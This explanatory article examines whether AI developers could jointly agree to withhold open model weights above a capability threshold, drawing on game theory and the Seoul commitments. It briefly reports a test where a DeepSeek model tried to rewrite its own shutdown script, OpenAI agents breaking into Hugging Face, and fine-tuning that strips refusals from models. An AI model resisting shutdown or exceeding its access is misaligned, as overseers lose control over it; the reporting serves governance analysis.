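# Agreements among AI developers not to release model weights above a shared capability threshold

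## What an agreement to withhold model weights would be

In a joint withholding agreement, two or more developers of artificial intelligence (AI) agree not to publish the weights of any model whose dangerous capabilities exceed a shared threshold. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Some companies post theirs for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access to the model. Nobody can recall weights after publication, which is the main reason for wanting developers to agree in advance on which models to withhold.

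### Weights, and two ways of sharing a model

The model behind a chatbot is mostly a very large file of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's answers. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that M4, a model from the Chinese start-up MiniMax, has 2.7 trillion of these numbers. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of their own choosing.

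An open-weight release means publishing that file for anyone to download. The release still counts as open-weight if the developer keeps its training data and code private. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats publication of the weights alone as sufficient. With hosted access, the developer keeps the file, and customers send questions through an app or programming interface and receive only the answers.

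A developer can offer the same model as a hosted service and also publish its weights. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, unveiled Kimi K3 on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days later because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reported in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the weights by July 27, after which other organisations could run K3 on their own machines.

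The developer gives up control at that point. A host can watch for abuse, close an account, fix a flaw for every user at once, or put filters around the model. These filters may matter a good deal. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a Concordia AI test in which a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Such guardrails run on the provider's side, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them, or can leave them out.

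### Why a release is final

Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them once other people have copies. If the developer later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version, but users might not adopt it.

Few people dispute that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Companies including Meta, Microsoft and Mistral conceded both points in July 2026 when they signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open weights. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its Claude models, agreed in a reply to the letter. He and the signatories disagree about whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

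Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying abilities remain in the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper sceptical of restrictions, cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. Deleting the abilities themselves would be a better defence if it worked. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tested existing removal methods on finished models, using harmless stand-ins such as geography facts and Perl programming. No method removed the target ability, withstood attack and left related skills intact all at once. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to the largest ones. But both researchers work at Reflection, an open-weight developer that signed the July letter and had a commercial reason to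 hope the methods would work.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to hold up better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, present this filtering as a way to build tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, and Tse and colleagues rank it among the most durable defences available. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does not help a firm that discovers a dangerous ability in a model it has already built, which is the situation a withholding agreement is meant to address.

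*The Open-Weight Paradox* raises the fair objection that researchers have also stripped safeguards from hosted models, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, by fine-tuning them, which is possible because many companies sell fine-tuning as a service. Keeping weights private does not make a model safe, but it lets the developer stop selling fine-tuning or turn a customer away. The largest open-weight models are also expensive to run and modify, which for a time limits misuse to people with money and skill. Tse and colleagues point out that this limit can fail if one capable team strips the safeguards and republishes the model for ordinary users to download.

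### What counts as an agreement

The definition requires developers to promise one another not to release model weights above a shared capability threshold. The word "understanding" is deliberately loose, and covers informal assent as well as signed contracts. Several other arrangements can keep weights off the internet without such a promise.

The most common kind is a company's own policy. DeepSeek published one on December 3, 2026. According to ChinaTechNews, it requires separate approvals for hosted service and for open weights, so a model approved for hosting is not automatically approved for open release. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available for download and with leading closed models. This is a real restraint, but DeepSeek can change it at any time without anyone else's agreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,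 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks, their own documents on thresholds and responses, in 2025.

When several firms with such policies withhold weights at about the same time, the result is parallel restraint. Ma describes MiniMax and DeepSeek both delaying the release of weights in late 2026. If each decided alone, they have no agreement, though an outsider would see the same behavior either way. The difference shows only when one firm changes its mind, because without an agreement the other has no grounds for complaint.

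A pledge can bring firms closer to such an agreement without setting a shared threshold. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, for instance, each signatory promises to set thresholds but chooses its own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, compares companies' policies and shows that most contain capability thresholds, each defined in the company's own terms. Two signatories could therefore build equally dangerous models, and one could publish the weights while the other withheld them, without either breaking its commitments.

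A law differs from an agreement because it binds firms that never consented. Amodei's proposal for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, would be a law of this kind. So would any Chinese rule on open releases, though Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged in August that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

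### The parts of a working agreement

Most thinking about how AI developers might bind one another is about pausing development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates." An agreement to withhold weights must also specify these, along with some other terms.

- Parties. The agreement binds only those who join, so it is worth little unless they include most of the developers that could soon build, and would otherwise publish, a model above the line.
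- A threshold. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it after fine-tuning. That puts the line lower than for a hosted model with the same abilities.
- A tester. A firm that grades its own model has an interest in the result. An outside tester would need the weights themselves, since asking a model questions gives only a lower bound on what a modified version could do. Felstead discusses one design for pauses in which each firm contracts separately with a common auditor.
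- The duty. Posting the file publicly is plainly out. But a developer might want to give weights to vetted researchers, or offer downloads to approved customers, and the text has to say whether either counts as release.
- Verification. Publication is a public act, so an open breach would come to light quickly, which is more than anyone can say of a secret training run. The harder things to catch are a lenient test that places a model just under the line, and a "leak" that was no accident.
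- A penalty. No punishment brings the weights back, so the penalty has to deter in advance. A forfeited deposit is one possibility. It should also cover departure: a firm that can resign on Monday and publish on Tuesday has promised very little.
- An end date, or a condition that ends the duty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with treaties between states, notes that most proposals envision an end because broad restrictions forgo the benefits of the technology. Weights add a more practical reason. Once an outsider publishes a comparable model, continued withholding protects very little.

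An arrangement could lack some of these and still meet the definition. For example, two firms that agree on a capability threshold but don't appoint a tester have made a joint withholding agreement, though probably a bad one.

### Three invented cases

Suppose two developers sign a two-year contract not to publish the weights of any model that a named laboratory finds able to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. This contract meets the definition, and a handshake agreement on the same terms would too. Either would still meet it if five rivals went on publishing similar models, although the agreement would then achieve little.

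Suppose one developer announces that it will withhold any such model and invites others to copy the rule. At this point it has only a policy. If three competitors each adopt the rule independently, the result is parallel restraint, even if the wording is identical. But if the first firm says it will hold back only as long as a particular rival does, and the rival replies that it will, that exchange is enough for an understanding. Some real documents are close to this boundary. Concordia AI and Z.AI invite other developers to build on their framework, which recommends suspending release when a model crosses certain red lines, but a firm that adopts the recommendation takes on no obligation to them.

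The last case is a trade body that publishes guidance saying its members should not release weights above a stated threshold. This alone is advice, and a member that ignores it breaks no promise. If the members voted for the guidance and each promised to follow it, or if the body expels those who don't, it starts to look like an agreement made through an intermediary. This is the hardest of the three cases for an outsider to classify, because the published text may be the same either way and the answer depends on what the members told each other.

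### Withholding and pausing

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still do nearly everything else: finish training the model, sell hosted access to it, use it internally and start on the next one. DeepSeek's two approvals and the gap between K3's launch and the planned release of its weights show that developers do decide separately whether to launch a model and whether to release its weights.

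Pause proposals would restrict far more than the release of weights. In the best-developed scheme, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it. Once notified, other developers stop developing and deploying similar models and hold back related research, according to the summary in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The public calls of 2026 to slow AI development also concern the pace of the work itself.

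For that reason, withholding weights costs less, at least for a company that already earns its money from hosted access. It also does less, because an agreement on weights does not address misuse of hosted models, theft of the weights, or anything a model might do inside the company that built it.

### Whether one exists

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement meets the definition. The nearest joint arrangement is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI reached with the White House in September. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists its four layers: controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a committee of the board. None of these requires the companies to keep weights private. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, as Stan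 (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Those auditors might one day test models against a shared threshold for release, but the four layers don't include one.

Other candidates are further from being such an agreement. A voluntary US framework from August, under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before launch, covers only closed models, according to Fortune (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that OpenAI has been working with the other two companies on safety, but no promise about weights is publicly known, and one would change little because these companies mostly sell hosted access. Developers also lack a shared threshold. Tse and colleagues wrote in November that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models "have not yet been articulated."

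Public evidence suggests that developers have no agreement to withhold model weights. Meta, Mistral and Nvidia, which any useful agreement would probably have to include, all signed the July letter, which warns policymakers against "premature restrictions on open models." A private understanding is still possible, and antitrust law would give its members a reason to keep it secret.

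## Why developers might break ranks

A firm that withholds its weights gives up whatever it would have earned by releasing them, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people. Each firm would therefore prefer that its rivals withhold their weights while it releases its own. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each party expects to do better by defecting. They were writing about spending on safety, but their argument applies to weights with little change. Here, defection means releasing weights that a firm had agreed to withhold, or leaving the agreement in order to release them.

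### A worked example

Suppose that ten firms can each build a model above the agreed capability threshold. A firm that publishes its weights gains 10 units. Each release does 2 units of harm to each of the ten firms and 10 to everyone else, for a total of 30. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

A firm deciding alone gains 10 from releasing its weights and bears 2 of the resulting harm, so it releases and ends up 8 better off. Its rivals' choices don't change this calculation, because their releases hurt the firm whether or not it releases too.

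| Other firms that release | Payoff from withholding | Payoff from releasing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 |
| 9 | −18 | −10 |

If all ten firms reason this way, each ends up with −10 when it could have had 0, and the rest of the world loses another 100.

The result depends on how many firms there are. With only two firms, each would still be 6 ahead if both released, so neither would have a selfish reason to want an agreement, even though outsiders would suffer badly. With these numbers, firms gain from joint restraint only when there are more than five. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that harm to the public becomes a collective-action problem for companies only if the companies lose by it too. Where they don't, a voluntary agreement offers them little, and restraint would have to come from conscience or law.

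The example also assumes that every release does new harm. The first dangerous model released would probably do most of the harm. Later ones would carry less marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that of the models and tools already available. This makes an agreement fragile after the first breach, since the second firm to release can argue, perhaps correctly, that it is changing very little.

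Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate: they trust each other, they gain a lot from joint restraint, they lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate, they gain little by breaking ranks, and they would all be harmed if nobody cooperated. An agreement on weights does fairly well at limiting the losses of a firm that holds back alone, because that firm can still sell hosted access. The agreement does worse at limiting what a firm gains by breaking ranks.

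### More rivals, more danger

An earlier paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), modelled a similar trap mathematically. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

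The teams also feel enmity, e, toward one another. When e is 0, they don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster with n teams is 1 − µ/(en), as long as µ is smaller than en. With µ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the five-team chance to 60%.

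At these settings, disaster is more likely when every team knows the others' capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. The chance is then 67% for two teams and 83% for five. This is a slight problem for a withholding agreement, which would probably require firms to share test results and so reveal their capabilities to each other. But Armstrong and colleagues recommend sharing discoveries and building trust to reduce enmity, so the net effect could be to raise or lower the risk.

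Their model describes a race for a single prize, but the second firm to publish weights still gets something. The model is therefore better evidence that restraint is harder when rivals are numerous and hostile than it is for any particular percentage. Adding teams can reduce the danger, though, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot.

### When a repeated agreement can hold

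Developers release new models every few months, so a firm that defects today will meet the same rivals again. Askell and colleagues point out that such problems are generally easier to solve when they repeat, because the parties can reward cooperation and retaliate against defection.

The condition is simple to derive. Let a round be one generation of models, and consider one firm's payoff per round:

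- D if it defects while the others comply
- C if everyone complies
- N if there is no agreement

Assume the others respond to any defection by abandoning the agreement for good. The firm's discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now.

A firm that always complies gets C in every round, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. One that defects gets D once and N in every round afterwards, worth D + δN/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when

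δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

Suppose D = 10, C = 6 and N = 4, which are again illustrative values and separate from the ten-firm example. The discount factor must be at least 4/6, or about 0.67. At exactly 4/6, both strategies are worth 18.

A firm's δ depends on how much it discounts the future and on the chance that the agreement will still matter next round. If a round lasts six months and the firm discounts the future at 10% a year, discounting alone gives a δ of about 0.95, which would seem easily high enough for an ordinary company to keep to the agreement. But if there is also a one-in-three chance each round that an outsider publishes a comparable model, δ drops to about 0.64, and the firm defects. Askell and colleagues have a related worry that if AI advances fast enough, development becomes more like a game that firms play once, and retaliation has no time to work.

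Slow detection also makes the agreement harder to sustain. If rivals take two rounds to establish that a firm has cheated, the firm collects D twice, and the required discount factor rises from 0.67 to 0.82.

The larger difficulty is punishing a developer that breaks the agreement. Members of a price-fixing cartel punish a cheat by cutting their own prices, which benefits customers. Here, the other developers would retaliate by publishing the dangerous weights they had agreed to keep private. If a firm joined because it believed its model was dangerous, rivals can guess that it won't publish. A company that makes its money from hosted access has even less reason to. The threat is therefore most believable from firms that were never very worried about releasing their weights, and if they carry it out, the public faces several dangerous models instead of one.

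The parties can't easily start again after one of them releases its weights. In most repeated games, players who fall out can go back to cooperating and recover most of what they had, but released weights stay public even if cooperation resumes. An agreement therefore needs a penalty other than releasing weights in return, such as a forfeited deposit or a sanction from an industry body.

### One defector is enough

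If ten firms sign and each independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With the same odds per firm, it would be about 90% for two firms, 77% for five and 36% for twenty. For a 95% chance that all ten comply, each firm would need about a 99.5% chance of complying.

Firms' decisions are unlikely to be independent, because firms watch each other, read the same news and answer to some of the same governments. With ten firms that are each 95% likely to comply, the chance that all ten comply could be as high as 95% if they tend to lapse together, and as low as 50% if their lapses never coincide. A common auditor or a shared scare might therefore help by aligning firms' decisions, even if it didn't make the average firm more reliable.

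Universal compliance matters more here than in many other agreements, because if one developer in ten releases its weights, anyone who wants a dangerous model can download one. An agreement to stop polluting a river, by contrast, still makes the river much cleaner if nine factories out of ten comply.

### Why firms release weights

The gain from releasing comes from different places for different firms.

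One reason a developer might break ranks is to gain adoption. When a model's weights are free, programmers can build on it without asking permission, and other companies can host it. This is especially useful to a firm without a famous name or enough computers. Moonshot, short of computing capacity for Kimi K3, could reach customers through other hosts once it published the weights. A firm in this position hopes to earn money later from paid hosting, support or the next model. An open-source-first developer distributes its models mainly by publishing their weights, so withholding its best model means withholding its main product. It could still publish weaker models below the threshold, but it would lose the extra adoption that the best model would bring.

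Other companies sell what people need to run a model. Nvidia sells chips, and cloud companies rent out computers. A good free model increases demand for both, so Nvidia gains from other developers' releases as well as its own. An agreement could therefore reduce its sales even if it never published a model itself. The loss might be modest, since closed developers also buy many chips.

A firm may also release weights to undercut a rival that charges for access. Customers won't pay much for a closed model if a free one does the same job. This tactic costs little for a company that makes its money elsewhere. Meta, for example, earns most of its revenue from advertising. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2024 that releasing models didn't hurt Meta's revenue as it would a closed provider's, because selling access to them wasn't Meta's business.

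An agreement would affect these firms differently. A firm that wants adoption gains most by releasing when everyone else is holding back, because it then has the only strong free model on offer. Its incentive to defect therefore grows as others comply. A firm that wants to undercut a closed rival would give up a way to push down that rival's prices. Companies that sell hosted access give up almost nothing by signing, so the firms most willing to sign are those whose behavior would change least.

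Closed developers could in principle compensate open ones for withholding weights. Askell and colleagues note that such transfers can make cooperation more likely when it benefits the group but leaves some members worse off. But paying a competitor to keep a product off the market would be hard to justify to an antitrust regulator.

### Seeing a release and proving a breach

Rivals can easily see when a firm releases a model's weights. To show that the release broke the agreement, they must also show that the model was above the threshold, and the firm will probably have test results that put it below.

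A developer may honestly report that a model is below the threshold and still be wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the company's thresholds and safeguards, treats any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. A model could pass a fair test in March and be found to exceed the threshold in September, when thousands of people already have copies. Askell and colleagues warn that where an agreement is unclear, other firms may have no clear line between compliance and defection on which to base a response.

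If the other members punish on weak evidence, they may destroy the agreement over an honest mistake, but waiting for proof encourages everyone to skew their tests a little. The usual advice from research on repeated games is to be somewhat forgiving, so that one misunderstanding doesn't lead to escalating distrust. Forgiveness is riskier with weights than with most things, because every release that the members overlook is permanent.

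### Promises that already depend on rivals

Some developers' policies explicitly take their rivals' behavior into account. The examples concern safeguards and the pace of development, not promises about weights, but they show how much restraint companies think they can maintain when others don't join in.

The clearest case is a clause that OpenAI published in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. The clause covers two levels of capability. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes "High" as able to amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" as able to create new ones. Before reducing its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also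 announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

OpenAI says it added the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom. The condition might work when both models are hosted, but it would do much less after an open-weight release. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so almost any hosted model with filters would count as more protective. OpenAI's judgment about overall risk would then be the main check against a large reduction in its safeguards.

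The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), and it may not last in this form. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and its Astra model had come close to the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

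Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the main justification was a collective-action problem in which the risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone.

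Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently voiced similar concerns, suggesting that no single company could slow down without regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still had an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors."

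This is fairly good evidence for the theory. A company withdrew a burdensome promise it had made on its own, and gave the reason Askell and colleagues would have predicted. The withdrawal is weaker evidence that competition was the only cause, since any firm that wants more freedom can blame its rivals.

In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If this is sincere, Anthropic prefers joint restraint to racing ahead while others wait. Game theorists call a game with such preferences a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Cooperation is easier there than in the ten-firm example, because a firm that trusts the others to cooperate has no reason to defect.

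Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, doubted the offer. He told reporters that Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take," according to Outlook Business, and he linked the offer to the company's planned stock-market listing. Anthropic doesn't have to act on a conditional promise until the condition is met, so the offer alone can't show whether he is right.

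In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Felstead notes that no lab paused, and thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

A conditional promise may work better for withholding weights than for pausing training. Favaro and Clark feared that developers would train in secret during a pause, but a developer gains no users by releasing weights in secret.

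### What could hold firms back anyway

For most of their paper, Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit, which they describe as a kind of worst case. Many of the people who run companies would not want to help someone build a weapon even if it paid. Firms also fear lawsuits, bad publicity and new regulation. Askell and colleagues think such pressures explain why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety.

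The pressures on companies to make their products safe are probably weaker for published weights. Customers punish a company whose product hurts them, but the victims of a misused model may never have used it, and the person misusing it has no reason to complain. A court would have to decide whether the developer was liable for what a stranger did after altering the model. A very large disaster could also cost more than the company is worth, and Askell and colleagues warn that firms may not take enough account of losses beyond what they could pay.

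Staff may have more influence. Dario Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media. Amodei accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom, and his evidence is his own experience at a company that benefits from a reputation for responsible practices. Hiring could also push developers toward releasing weights, because many researchers like to publish their work and an open-source-first developer can recruit them by promising openness.

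Firms sometimes hold back without an agreement. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also called for shared rules, arguing that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind. So a large company can show some restraint by itself, though OpenAI evidently doesn't want to rely on that.

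The ten-firm example gives a rough idea of how much backlash would stop firms from releasing. Releasing is worth 8 to a firm before any backlash. Suppose the first firm to release loses 10 in customers, staff and goodwill, but firms that release after it face no backlash. A firm then does better by complying only if it is more than 80% sure that all the others will comply. If each rival is 95% reliable, a firm with four rivals can be 81% sure, which is just enough. A firm with nine rivals can be only 63% sure, so it would take a backlash of about 13 to stop it from releasing.

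## What the Seoul commitments require of open-weight releases

In May 2024, sixteen AI developers promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks at a tolerable level. Several of them, including Meta and the French company Mistral, regularly published model weights. Read literally, the promise would stop a signatory from publishing the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model. But each company decides what is tolerable, and the text has no rule on open-weight release.

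### How the commitments came about

At the first international AI safety summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before launch. Three of the four had not done so by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

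Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit in Seoul, and on its opening day, May 21, they announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) names the first signatories:

- United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI
- Canada: Cohere
- France: Mistral
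- United Arab Emirates: G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute
- South Korea: Naver and Samsung Electronics
- China: Zhipu AI, which now calls itself Z.AI

The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each adopted one before the summit, and the commitments drew on all three, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy.

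Nvidia, the American coding start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax signed later, bringing the total to twenty. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, although both joined a separate set of Chinese commitments in December 2024 (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

### What the signatories promised

The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four bear most directly on releasing a model. Each company undertakes to:

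1. Assess a model's risks before deploying it, and where appropriate before and during training. The assessment should consider how well safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse."
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and check how close its models are to them.
3. Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds.
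4. Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the line. "In the extreme," it will not develop or deploy the model at all.

The other paragraphs of the commitments cover investment in safety, internal responsibility, and openness with the public and governments. A company can keep details private if publishing them would increase risk or give away too much commercial information. It can also change its approach if it explains the change publicly.

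Each signatory also had to publish a safety framework showing how it met these promises. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris on February 10–11, 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025).

Model weights appear in the Seoul commitments only as something to protect from theft. The signatories promise strong security for "unreleased model weights," which suggests that the drafters expected companies to release some weights and chose not to regulate those releases.

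### Applying the text to an invented model

Suppose a signatory called Alder wants to publish the weights of a new model. Under the biological weapons threshold in Alder's framework, a novice using the model must have no more than a 10% chance of completing the main steps in making a dangerous virus. Alder's tests produce three estimates of that chance.

| How the novice uses the model | Chance of success |
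|---|---|
| Downloaded, with its trained refusals intact | 3% |
| Downloaded, after someone has removed the refusals | 15% |
| Hosted by Alder, with filters and monitoring | 4% |

Alder first has to decide whether the commitments cover this model. They apply only to "frontier AI," meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed models, so Alder could argue that its model falls outside the definition. This is a serious gap, because a model doesn't become less dangerous when a rival releases a better one. Suppose, though, that Alder accepts its model is covered.

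Publishing model weights almost certainly counts as deployment under the commitments, although they don't define the word. Alder could say that it merely posts a file and that the people who download it do the deploying, but that reading would exempt the form of access over which a developer has the least control. At least one signatory, Meta, doesn't read the promise that way. Its *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, which it wrote to meet the commitments, covers "developing and releasing" frontier AI.

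Alder must then decide whether to assess changes that other people might make to the model. The text doesn't mention fine-tuning, but people routinely fine-tune popular open-weight models, sometimes to remove refusals, so such changes are hard to call unforeseeable. Tse and colleagues say a developer must try to remove its own model's refusals this way before publishing the weights. They also recommend giving auditors full access to the weights.

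OpenAI ran tests of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. The larger model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, which suggests the marginal risk on this measure was small. So a signatory can assess modification if it chooses to, but the commitments let it decide what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

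The hardest question for Alder is whether a safeguard that users can remove counts as a mitigation. Alder can publish only if it does, because the relevant figure is 3% with the safeguard counted and 15% without it.

The text gives some support to each answer. Paragraph III lists "modifying system behaviours" as an example mitigation, which would include training a model to refuse. But paragraph I requires companies to consider how effective their mitigations are. Tse and colleagues report that researchers broke leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tse and colleagues still consider removable safeguards somewhat useful because they can prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users.

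For Alder's threshold, 15% is the better figure, because a novice can download a copy from which someone more skilled has already removed the refusals. Alder has no mitigation that would bring the risk below 10% after publication, so paragraph IV rules out an open-weight release but not hosted access, where the risk is 4%. On a strict reading, the Seoul commitments can therefore require a company to withhold a model's weights while it continues to sell access to the model.

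If Alder used the 3% figure and published the weights, it might discover its mistake a month later. The commitments call for assessing risk throughout a model's life, but Alder could not withdraw the weights by then. Tse and colleagues say the response would have to shift to the wider ecosystem, including the platforms that host downloads.

### Why this is not a joint withholding agreement

Suppose another signatory, Birch, has built an equally dangerous model. Birch bases its threshold on marginal risk. It will withhold weights only if releasing them would raise a novice's chance of success by more than 5 percentage points over what downloadable models already allow. The best downloadable model gives a novice a 14% chance. Birch's model gives 15%, only 1 point more, so Birch publishes the weights.

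Alder and Birch have both kept their promises, although Alder withheld its weights and Birch released them. If other developers copy Birch, ten releases could together raise the novice's chance from 14% to 24%, even if none adds more than 1 percentage point. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation and advise developers to review their thresholds as capabilities grow.

At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they would aim to develop shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Tse and colleagues note that a United Nations scientific panel was still calling shared thresholds an urgent need in July 2026.

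Each signatory also judges its own compliance. The commitments encourage companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain how, "if at all," outsiders are involved. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) singles out Anthropic and G42 for having promised, by May 2025, to commission outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks.

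The commitments also include no penalty. The companies made their promises publicly, alongside two governments, and did not make them conditional on each other's behavior. Alder therefore has no claim against Birch, even if Birch ignores its own threshold. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether it would make such commitments mandatory, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves."

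California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, or face a fine. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation and point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could make Alder keep to its 10% threshold, but it wouldn't make Birch adopt the same one.

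### Who published a framework

The clearest test of compliance is whether each company published a framework on time. Ten of the first sixteen signatories had published a framework or a draft of one by the Paris deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. xAI's was a draft, which it didn't finalise until August 2025. The other six, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu, had published nothing.

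The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies a few days after the deadline. It found that ten had failed to fulfil every part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and Mistral. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B−.

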